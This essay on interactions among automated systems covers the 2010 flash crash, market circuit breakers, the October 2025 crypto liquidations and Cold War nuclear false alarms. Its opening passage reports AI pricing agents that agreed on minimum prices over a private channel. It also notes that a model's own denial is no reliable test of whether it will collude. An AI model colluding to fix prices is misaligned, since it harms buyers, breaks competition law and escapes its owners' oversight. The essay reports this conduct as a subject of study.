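Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight AI agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had agreed on minimum prices. This was explicit rather than tacit collusion, and human managers who did the same would have formed a cartel.

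Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence is ambiguous because competing sellers with identical costs and products should also end up at the same price, just above cost. The markup over the wholesale price of 10 would help distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic's account of the game does not include it. The agreed price floors are much clearer evidence of collusion, and they suggest that a communication channel between sellers' agents is a risk even when its owners intended it for something else.

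### Shared software and the law

Competition law deals mainly with agreements between companies. Companies that agree to fix prices break existing law whether or not they use an algorithm to do it. But Clark and Ershov explained in 2023 that in most jurisdictions a company that adopts pricing software on its own commits no violation, even if the result is tacit collusion. Authorities have looked for communication between competitors because collusion is hard to prove from prices alone. Calvano and colleagues point out that there was also little risk in being lenient, because tacit collusion seemed extremely difficult for people to achieve.

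Courts have more to examine when competitors share software. If competitors send data to one developer, whose program recommends a price to each of them, the developer can act as the hub of a cartel and its customers as the spokes. In 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs made such claims in more than 20 American lawsuits against RealPage, which makes software for setting apartment rents. Another suit accused Las Vegas hotel operators of coordinating through a program called Rainmaker.

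In August 2025 a US federal appeals court, in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, upheld the dismissal of a case over the Las Vegas hotels' software. The plaintiffs had by then dropped the claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves, and the court held that hotels do not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same software. But in November the Justice Department proposed a settlement that would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' current confidential data to recommend rents. California went further with Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, which prohibits using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade.

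None of this applies to two sellers whose separate programs learn to follow each other. Sellers who rent the same language model are closer to this case than to RealPage's customers, provided that the model does not carry data from one to the other. Fish and colleagues ensured this in their experiment by keeping the models' exchanges out of later training. It is less certain how a court would treat a price floor that two AI agents had agreed on without their owners' knowledge, but the Justice Department has signalled that ignorance is a poor excuse. In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, department official Daniel Glad said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He was describing what prosecutors expect of a company's compliance programme, and his remark did not make tacit collusion illegal.

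Several economists would rather regulate the pricing rule than search for an agreement. An authority can obtain a pricing program and run it, which it can't do with a strategy in a manager's head. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts could demand the software of suspected colluders and test it in a simulation of their market. Clark and Ershov propose testing some programs before companies use them, and flagging any that punish a rival's price cut in order to keep prices high.

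Such a test would suit a Q-learning program better than a language model, whose behaviour may change with a single sentence in its instructions. Nor could the authority rely on asking the model. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not. Even a Q-learning program might pass if the authority tested it against the wrong opponent, since most of the collusion between Calvano's programs disappeared when they faced an unfamiliar one. The authority would need to run actual competitors' programs together for long enough to let them adapt.

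## Trading algorithms in the flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs on a financial exchange affect one another within seconds, whereas sellers' pricing programs can take weeks. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Economists still disagree about the cause of the crash, and investigators did not trace it to a faulty program like Knight Capital's.

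### Futures, liquidity and fast traders

The steep fall began in a futures market. A futures contract fixes a price today for a trade that the two sides settle later. The E-mini, which trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies and settles in cash. Each contract is worth $50 times the index (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, *The Flash Crash*), which was a little over $50,000 in May 2010. A fund that owns many shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, because the seller profits from the futures when share prices fall.

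A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts without moving the price much. This depends on the orders waiting near the current price. Suppose buyers have placed orders for 500 contracts at 1,100 and another 500 at 1,099.75, the next price down. Someone can sell 100 contracts at 1,100 without changing the price, but selling 900 uses up the orders at 1,100 and pushes the price down to 1,099.75. If most of the remaining buyers then cancel their orders, another sale of 900 will push the price down much further.

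Market makers supply many of the waiting orders. They offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earn the difference. They try not to hold many contracts, since a falling price would cost them more than they earn. High-frequency traders also buy and sell all day while holding few contracts, but their programs trade far more often. Kirilenko and colleagues classified only 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, but these did about a third of E-mini trading in the three days before the crash. The exchange did not require any of them to keep trading when conditions were bad.

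### From 2:32 to 3:08

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official reconstruction of the crash, written by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces its summary. All times here are New York time.

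Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. By 2:30 the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5 per cent, and waiting orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shares. The regulators did not name the company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not meant to disrupt the market.

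The company used an algorithm that was set to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the order was completed. On an earlier day, the company had sold at least as many contracts as it did on 6 May, using a mixture of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell that day, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

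High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers, and they built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, while the algorithm was also selling. The price of the E-mini fell about 3 per cent in those four minutes.

The fall soon spread to shares through arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it, or an equivalent, where it is more expensive. When the E-mini became cheaper than the shares in its index, arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold the shares. Many also sold SPY, an exchange-traded fund that follows the same index and trades like a share. These trades normally keep prices close together. On 6 May they supplied some of the buying that the E-mini market lacked, but they did so by moving the selling into the share market.

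By 2:45 too few buyers wanted to keep the contracts, and the high-frequency traders were mostly passing them back and forth. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 these traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of all E-mini trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts. The value of waiting orders to buy fell to $58 million, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent to its low of 1,056.

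At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard, Stop Logic, paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Stop Logic acts when the next trades would trigger a chain of automatic sell orders and carry the price outside a preset range, which for the E-mini was six index points. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then found a new starting price by auction, as it does at the start of each trading day. The price steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

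### How resales speed up the seller

The algorithm's rule used trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more contracts, but volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly.

Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute for reasons of their own. The algorithm starts by selling 900. If investors buy these and keep them, the total volume is 10,900, so the algorithm sells 981 in the next minute and then settles at about 989 a minute. Its own sales count towards the volume it follows, but the effect soon levels off.

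Now suppose that traders resell each of its contracts *k* times within the minute before somebody keeps it. Every contract the algorithm sells then adds 1 + *k* to the volume, and 9 per cent of that returns as extra sales in the next minute. The loop gain is therefore

*g* = 0.09 × (1 + *k*)

If *g* is below 1, the algorithm's sales settle at 900 ÷ (1 − *g*) contracts a minute. With four resales, *g* is 0.45 and the algorithm sells about 1,640 a minute. With nine, *g* is 0.9 and it sells 9,000 a minute, ten times its starting rate, although investors' demand for the contracts has not risen. With eleven, *g* is 1.08 and sales keep growing until the order is complete.

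Nobody knows the gain on 6 May, but the algorithm certainly ran much faster than it would have on an ordinary day. Over the previous three days, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, an average of about 99 contracts changed hands per second. At that pace, 9 per cent of the volume is about 530 contracts a minute, and the order would have taken a little over two hours and twenty minutes. To finish in 20 minutes without exceeding 9 per cent of volume, the algorithm needed an average volume of at least 41,000 contracts a minute, about seven times the average for the previous three days.

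Resales can explain only part of that increase. High-frequency traders' share of the whole day's volume was 29 per cent, down from 34 per cent, so other traders' volume must have grown even more than theirs. Some of those other traders were reacting to the news or to the falling price. Their trades would also have sped up the algorithm, because its rule did not distinguish between a panic and a healthy market.

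### Shares for a penny

The E-mini was recovering by 2:46, but trading in many individual shares was just starting to break down. Firms that normally supplied orders to buy and sell had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so staff could check what was happening. When prices fell across the market, many of these systems stopped at the same time.

Staff had good reasons to hesitate before restarting the algorithms. The prices might have come from bad data, the exchanges might later cancel some trades and leave a firm with only half of a hedged position, or a disaster might have occurred that the firm had not yet heard about. Some firms resumed with less generous offers, and many left the market. Others traded by hand but could follow only a few stocks because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Firms that usually filled small investors' orders themselves sent most of them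 to the exchanges, where those orders competed for the few remaining buyers.

Each pause protected the firm that had programmed it, but many firms used similar thresholds and paused together, which removed buyers just as small investors' automatic stop-loss orders were adding sellers. A stop-loss order is an instruction to a broker to sell a share once it has fallen to a chosen price. It usually then becomes a market order, which is filled at the best price available, however low.

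Market makers had to quote both a buying and a selling price at all times. Those who did not want to trade could meet this obligation with a "stub quote", a price so far from the market that they expected no one to accept it. Once the genuine orders had gone, market orders matched with stub quotes, and in some shares the best price available was a penny. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

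The exchanges cancelled those trades that evening, but not the trades of investors who had sold at 55 per cent below the earlier price. The worst prices affected a small part of the market, since over 98 per cent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. Exchange-traded funds were the most affected, and made up about 70 per cent of the securities in which the exchanges cancelled trades, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

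Differences between exchanges may have made the crash worse. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share when its price moved sharply, but the same share continued to trade elsewhere. Some people told the regulators that this sent sell orders to venues with fewer buyers, while others thought the slowdown had attracted buyers to New York. The preliminary report did not settle which view was right. It also noted that two exchanges had stopped sending orders to a third, NYSE Arca, shortly before 2:40 p.m. The rules allowed this when an exchange repeatedly took more than a second to reply.

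### What the figures measure

Accounts of the crash give durations from a few seconds to over half an hour, and losses from 1.7 per cent to a trillion dollars, because the figures measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 15 seconds, 1.7% | The E-mini's final drop, from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 |
| 4½ minutes, over 5% | The E-mini's fall from 2:41 to its low; SPY fell over 6% |
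| About 20 minutes | How long the algorithm took to sell 75,000 contracts, from 2:32 to 2:51; also the period from 2:40 to 3:00 in which the exchanges later cancelled extreme trades |
| 36 minutes | The time from the start of the sale, at 2:32, to the E-mini's near-complete recovery, at 3:08 |
| Nearly 1,000 points | The Dow's loss since the previous day's close at its lowest point, including what it had lost before the crash |
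| 348 points | The Dow's loss at the end of the day |
| About $1 trillion | A widely repeated estimate of how much less American shares were worth at the low point |

The trillion dollars was a temporary fall in market value. The main indexes closed about 3 per cent down, and investors who did not trade that afternoon lost only that much. Those who sold near the bottom took real losses, and the buyers of their shares made matching gains.

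### The dispute over the cause

The official report says the large sale triggered the fall and the reactions of other automated systems made it so deep. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said "there was no one culprit". The dispute is mostly over how much the sale mattered.

The report's figures are good evidence that the algorithm's sell order mattered a lot. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their positions sold a net total of over 80,000 E-mini contracts, while investors who were adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The algorithm sold 35,000, enough to account for the whole gap of about 30,000. Simple subtraction suggests that without it, buying would have slightly exceeded selling, but some of the buyers came only for the lower price and some of the other sellers were reacting to the fall.

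CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, defended the sale as a legitimate hedge. It said the order made up 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while it was being executed. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the seller accounted for under 5 per cent of sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

The algorithm's low share of volume in the steepest minutes of the decline is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rule based on the previous minute's volume lags whenever trading speeds up. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, sales equal to 9 per cent of the first minute's volume are only 4.5 per cent of the second's. The algorithm could therefore have sold at an increasing rate while its share of volume fell.

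CME Group's point about the recovery is a stronger objection. The algorithm sold about 2,700 contracts a minute in the 13 minutes to 2:45 (35,000 in total), then over 6,000 a minute for roughly six minutes (the other 40,000). If its sales alone had determined the price, the E-mini should have fallen faster after 2:45. It rose instead because buyers had returned, which suggests that the sale could cause a crash only while there were few buy orders.

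Five years later, CME Group (2015) went further and said that it and the regulators had concluded that "the Flash Crash was not caused by the futures market". This claim is hard to reconcile with the regulators' report, which says that liquidity collapsed first in the E-mini. CME Group also earns fees from E-mini trading, which gave it a reason to defend that market.

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed for the crash, traded differently during it. Their data were unusually good, covering every E-mini transaction and the accounts on both sides of it. They compared second-by-second changes in the 16 high-frequency accounts' holdings with changes in the price, during the crash and on the three previous days. The relationship did not change significantly while prices fell, but it did for the slower market makers, some of whom left the market.

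The high-frequency traders' usual behaviour was not especially helpful in a crash. They tended to buy just before the price rose and sell just before it fell, whereas market makers tend to buy as it falls. In the days before the crash, high-frequency traders made 34 per cent of the purchases that accepted a waiting offer. Their share rose to 58 per cent for the last hundred contracts before the price went up, and fell to 15 per cent for the first hundred at the new price. They seem to have spotted small price moves early and accepted the old offers before slower traders could withdraw them.

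The high-frequency traders could not have absorbed the sale. Their joint holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and those of the slower market makers never exceeded 1,500, while the order was to sell 75,000. When the high-frequency traders sold 2,000 contracts shortly before the bottom, they were returning their holdings to the normal level. This probably made the fall worse, but it required no panic or change of strategy. Their programs had traded the same way on Wednesday without visible harm, but on Thursday the market had far fewer buyers.

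The study does not cover orders that traders cancelled, and it describes how holdings and prices moved together without establishing which caused which. It also does not independently confirm the official account, because the regulators drew on an early version of the study when they wrote their report.

Another explanation, proposed by Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, is that arbitrage between markets broke down. Arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller in one market to buyers in all the others. If they stop, the seller has to find buyers locally and the price falls much further. According to an article at INSEAD Knowledge, prices in different venues stopped matching just before the crash, and the first shares to show such gaps were also the first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. Their account need not contradict the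 official one, since arbitrage could have spread the fall to shares at first and then failed when prices became too erratic to compare.

The speed of the sale probably mattered as well as its size. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, compared the price falls in five crashes with those that a theory of trading costs predicted for the amounts sold. The temporary fall in 2010 was larger than predicted, which they take as a sign that rapid selling makes prices fall further. The fund company's earlier sale fits this explanation. It was at least as large but took hours and caused no comparable crash, though the market was also calmer that day.

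### The charges against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors and the CFTC accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone can accept them. A large false sell order signals to other traders and their programs that the price is likely to fall. The spoofer can then buy at a lower price, cancel the order and sell when the price recovers.

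According to the charges, Sarao used an automated program that kept large sell orders a few price levels above the market and moved them as the price moved. On 6 May it ran for over two hours. Its orders were worth about $170 million to $200 million at a time and made up between a fifth and nearly a third of all waiting sell orders. The program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times and then cancelled them. The CFTC alleged that the resulting imbalance between sell and buy orders contributed to the conditions that led to the crash.

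His orders may well have discouraged buyers when there were already too few. But he switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. The authorities also accused him of using similar methods on many other days, none of which had a comparable crash. His orders also added far less in real sales than the fund company's $4.1 billion. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, which established that he had deceived other traders but not that he had caused the crash. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

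Even if Sarao's role was larger than it appears, the crash would still count as an unintended interaction, because he wanted small price moves that he could profit from, not a collapse that led to a federal investigation. The fund company's sale remains the best-supported trigger. Its effect depended on a shortage of buyers, to which Sarao may have contributed, and on other firms' programs, which sold, traded contracts with each other or stopped trading.

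### Halts and price bands

The five-second pause in the E-mini is the best-known evidence for circuit breakers, automatic rules that interrupt trading when a price leaves a set range. The price had been falling by more than 0.1 per cent a second and turned around as soon as trading resumed. The regulators and CME Group both credited the pause for the reversal. The timing suggests they were right, but one reversal can't prove it, since the fall might have ended anyway. If the pause helped, it must have done so largely by giving programs time to replace their orders, because five seconds was too short for most people to work out what was happening.

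When the exchange paused trading in the E-mini, all sales of it stopped while new orders accumulated. Pauses inside individual trading firms instead removed those firms' orders while sales continued. One lesson in the official report was that a liquidity crisis can develop if many firms withdraw at the same moment.

The SEC and the exchanges soon introduced pauses for individual shares. From June 2010, if the price of a share in the S&P 500 moved 10 per cent within five minutes, every American exchange stopped trading it for five minutes. Because the same rule applied everywhere, a share could no longer trade slowly in New York and at full speed elsewhere. In September the SEC extended the rule to shares in the larger Russell 1000 index and some exchange-traded funds, and later that year it banned stub quotes.

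These pauses had a weakness, because only a trade at a bad price could trigger one. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing them with price bands, known as "limit up-limit down". For most large shares the band extends 5 per cent above and below the average price of the last five minutes, and is wider at certain times of day. Exchanges may not carry out trades outside the band. If the market remains at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A single mistaken order therefore does little harm, and the price can still move further after a pause if the share's value has really changed.

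The authorities also revised the circuit breakers that halt the whole share market. None was triggered on 6 May 2010. The old rules required a fall of at least 10 per cent in the Dow, and after 2:30 in the afternoon a 10 per cent fall no longer caused a halt. Since 2013, except late in the afternoon, trading has stopped for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The main indexes lost over 4 per cent before the flash crash and another 5 to 6 per cent during it, so the new rules would have stopped the market.

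The new market-wide rule had its main test in March 2020, when the spread of Covid-19 set off the 7 per cent halt on four days. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and the index did not fall by 13 per cent on any of those days. This is encouraging, but nobody can know what prices would have done without the halts.

Market-wide trading halts worked much worse in China. Its stock exchanges began 2016 with a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a leading index fell 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day after it fell 7 per cent. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first day of trading, and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour. The authorities suspended the rule that evening. The likely cause of the repeated halts is what economists call a magnet effect, in which investors rush to sell before a halt traps them and so bring the halt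 closer. The small gap between the two limits made this worse, because investors knew after the first halt that a further fall of only 2 percentage points would close the market for the day. The wider gap in the American rule gives investors less reason to rush.

### 24 August 2015

The price bands caused new problems on Monday 24 August 2015. Chinese shares had fallen steeply overnight, and many American investors wanted to sell as soon as the market opened at 9:30. The Dow lost over 1,000 points in the first few minutes. There were 1,278 trading halts that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded products, compared with a few dozen on an ordinary day. Most were in exchange-traded funds.

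An exchange-traded fund depends on arbitrage to keep its price close to the value of the shares it owns. If the fund becomes too cheap, traders buy it and sell the shares. To do this they need to know what the shares are worth and be able to sell them. That morning many shares listed in New York opened late, and others stopped trading when they reached their price bands. Traders could not value the funds reliably or protect themselves against a loss, so they offered very low prices or none. One of the largest funds that followed the S&P 500 briefly traded about a quarter below its previous close, although the index was down only about 5 per cent.

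The funds' own halts then prolonged the problem. A fund that reopened with too few buyers could fall to its lower price band and halt again. The bands also limit rises, so a fund recovering from an unrealistically low price could trigger another halt on its way back up. Each halt also removed a price that traders needed to value other securities. The rules treated each security separately, even though the securities' prices depended on one another.

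The bands did prevent shares of large companies from selling for a penny, as some had in 2010. Exchanges later gave reopening prices more room to adjust and made halts last longer when a large imbalance between buyers and sellers remains. These changes address repeated halts in the same fund, but they do less about a fund that trades while many of the shares it holds do not. Halting the entire market avoids that problem only by stopping a great deal of trading that is working normally.

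### Forced sales in crypto, October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges have no market-wide circuit breaker, and many of them automate liquidation, the forced sale of a position bought with borrowed money. Share investors usually have more time to respond when such a position loses value. On a cryptocurrency exchange, a customer can put down $1,000 and take a position worth $10,000. A 10 per cent fall in the price would wipe out the customer's money, so the exchange's program sells the position shortly before that point. Each forced sale can lower the price enough to cause the next. The strength of this feedback loop depends on how many customers have borrowed and how many buyers are waiting.

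On Friday 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices began to fall. Within 24 hours exchanges had liquidated positions worth more than $19 billion, belonging to about 1.6 million traders, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Customers had borrowed to take most of these positions, so their own losses were smaller. Bitcoin lost more than a tenth of its value at the worst point, and some smaller coins briefly lost well over half. CoinGlass warned that the true liquidation total was probably higher, because Binance, the largest exchange, did not report every liquidation.

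Some exchanges ran out of buyers for the positions they had to close. As a last resort, their programs used auto-deleveraging, which closes other customers' profitable positions to balance the books. This protects the exchange but can harm traders who have hedged. A trader who had bet on a price fall on one exchange and placed an equal bet on a rise on another was protected until a program closed the profitable bet. The trader then had to sell the other position quickly or carry the risk, and either choice left less liquidity for everyone else.

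Binance's liquidation program also relied on a false price. Many customers had borrowed against USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar. Its price fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed much closer to a dollar on other markets. Because the program used Binance's own price, it liquidated customers who had enough security at the prices on other markets. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation and changed how it valued such tokens. It maintained that the general fall in prices had reached its lowest point before USDe lost its value. If so, the faulty valuation added to the liquidations but did not start them.

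The programs involved in October 2025 followed fixed rules, much like the selling algorithm of 2010. Language models had only begun to trade with real money. A week after the liquidations, the start-up Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade crypto futures, with the same instructions and market data. When the contest ended in early November, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost over 60 per cent. These results suggest that models from different companies do not necessarily trade alike, but thousands of customers using the same model might. The contest could not test this because each model had only one account, and the $60,000 total was far too little to move the price of bitcoin.

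## False alarms in nuclear warning systems

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, slightly less time than passed between the start of the big sale and the recovery in the flash crash. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, whereas the exchanges could cancel the worst trades on the evening of the crash. Both countries built warning systems in which computers look for signs of an attack and people judge whether the attack is real.

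### From sensor to alert

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the American system worked. Satellites detected the infrared light of a burning rocket motor and compared it with the light of earlier Soviet launches. Ground radars then tracked the missile. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physical effects, so something that fools one should not fool the other.

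Most of the data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, whose computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado analysed it. NORAD sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and the Pentagon's backup in Maryland. All three also received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, so their staff could compare NORAD's results with the sensor data.

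When warning data looked suspicious, duty officers at the command posts first held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, more senior people joined a threat assessment conference, and some forces took steps to protect themselves. The last stage, a missile attack conference, would have included the president.

The command posts held first-stage conferences often, because satellites sensitive enough to detect every launch also detect other sources of heat. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about signals that might have been a threat to North America, or nearly two of the latter a week. They held four threat assessment conferences in the same period and, up to then, had never held a missile attack conference.

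### Launch on warning

Launching on warning means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands. The purpose is to use land-based missiles before an enemy can destroy them in their silos. The United States added this option to its war plan in the late 1970s (National Security Archive, 2019). Officials often called it "launch under attack". The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically, but Strategic Air Command used "launch under attack" for a launch that waited for confirmation.

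A 1975 RAND Corporation study found that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. If an attack takes 30 minutes to arrive, that leaves at most 23 minutes to detect it, check the data, reach the president and make a decision. The president had three to seven of those minutes to decide, according to former CIA director Robert Gates, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

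Missiles launched from submarines near the coast left even less time to respond. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon registered a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom later said the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

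Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, supported the option of a quick launch as a deterrent, because an attacker could not count on catching the missiles on the ground. Odom wanted it cancelled, arguing that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would hit silos the Soviet Union had already emptied. Under a directive from the Reagan administration, the United States would not rely irrevocably on a quick launch, but would leave Soviet planners unsure whether it might attempt one. This uncertainty may deter an attack, but it also obliges the other side to prepare for the fastest response.

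### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) contains Brown's secret report to Carter on the incident. A simulated attack meant for testing had entered NORAD's live warning display. The computers then passed the warning, as designed, to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

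Software for testing NORAD's computers had got into the live system, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how this happened. Newspapers blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive rejects this account.

The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. But within a minute officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that their direct feeds did not match NORAD's display, which showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. The radars that should have detected them were working normally and had detected none. Brown wrote that officials conclusively dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. *November 9, 1979*, a note on an Air Force history site, says eight minutes passed before NORAD was confident there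 was no attack.

Accounts disagree about whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, also describes a full alert of bombers and missiles. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered extra alert measures for any nuclear force. Brown had reason to make the alarm look contained, but he was writing in secret to a president who could have checked.

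Some later accounts of the November 1979 alarm may include details from June 1980, when bomber crews did start their engines. The best-known story about these alarms has also been given both dates. In Gates's version, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive placed these calls in November 1979, whereas Kimball places them on 3 June 1980. June seems more likely. The alarm that night began at 2:26 and came from a fault that wrote twos instead of zeros, which would explain 2,200 though not 250. In November, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a later posting by the National Security Archive.

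After the November alarm, NORAD built a separate test centre so that engineers would no longer test software on the live system. The centre cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

### The failed chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

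At 2:26 a.m. SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff saw nothing unusual. The fault was downstream of NORAD's own displays, and the staff had no way of seeing what their computers were sending out. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack, which left him little more discretion than a program would have had. He sent the crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

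SAC's screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon received a warning of submarine-launched missiles. The president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off and waited, according to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown.

Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts rejected the warning within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the posts were seeing different things. The randomness of the fault helped them, because if the chip had sent every post the same plausible number, only the sensor data would have shown that the warning was false.

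The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference extended the alert, because it also triggered protective measures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off and left the ground after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

Three days later NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the fault recurred. Bomber crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) says that officials did not escalate this second alarm to a threat assessment conference, although GAO later listed one for that day. Investigators blamed the fault on a 46-cent chip.

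NORAD changed the line-check messages to remove the space for missile numbers, and installed a display of its outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. This gave the duty officer the discretion he had lacked on 3 June.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. In 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" in these years. Both statements can be true, because the senators were thinking of a missile launch, which would have required many more decisions, while bomber crews reacted to a false signal almost at once.

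### Stanislav Petrov and the Oko satellites

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system, Oko, reported an American missile launch, and then four more. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds as a launch. The program that should have filtered out such reflections did not, according to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster.

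Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellites' command centre near Moscow. He later said that his staff spent the first 15 seconds in shock. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which draws on an interview with him, recounts that the computer had classified the signal without human input and that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. In less than five minutes, Petrov decided that the alarm was false and reported it as such. He described "a funny feeling in my gut" and knew that the system had flaws. In later interviews, he said he would have expected far more than five missiles in a real attack.

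Specialists in Soviet forces accept Petrov's description of the night but dispute the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war. He ran only the satellite part of the warning system, and at least three more command centres stood between him and a decision. The specialists also argue that Soviet plans at the time were to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. On this view, the general staff would at most have issued a preliminary command to ready the forces, and no missile would have left its silo until warheads had exploded on Soviet territory.

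The National Security Archive broadly supports this account but notes that Soviet strategy is largely undocumented and that a faster launch was becoming more plausible by the early 1980s. The evidence is therefore too thin to say that one man averted a war, though his judgement may still have made a difference. The alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and officers higher up would have had less reason to doubt a warning that the satellite centre had confirmed.

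### When one side's precaution is the other's warning

Each of the three alarms began and ended inside one country's system, and neither side's warning system was reacting to the other's. American computers sent false warnings to command posts, and a Soviet satellite sent misleading data to a computer.

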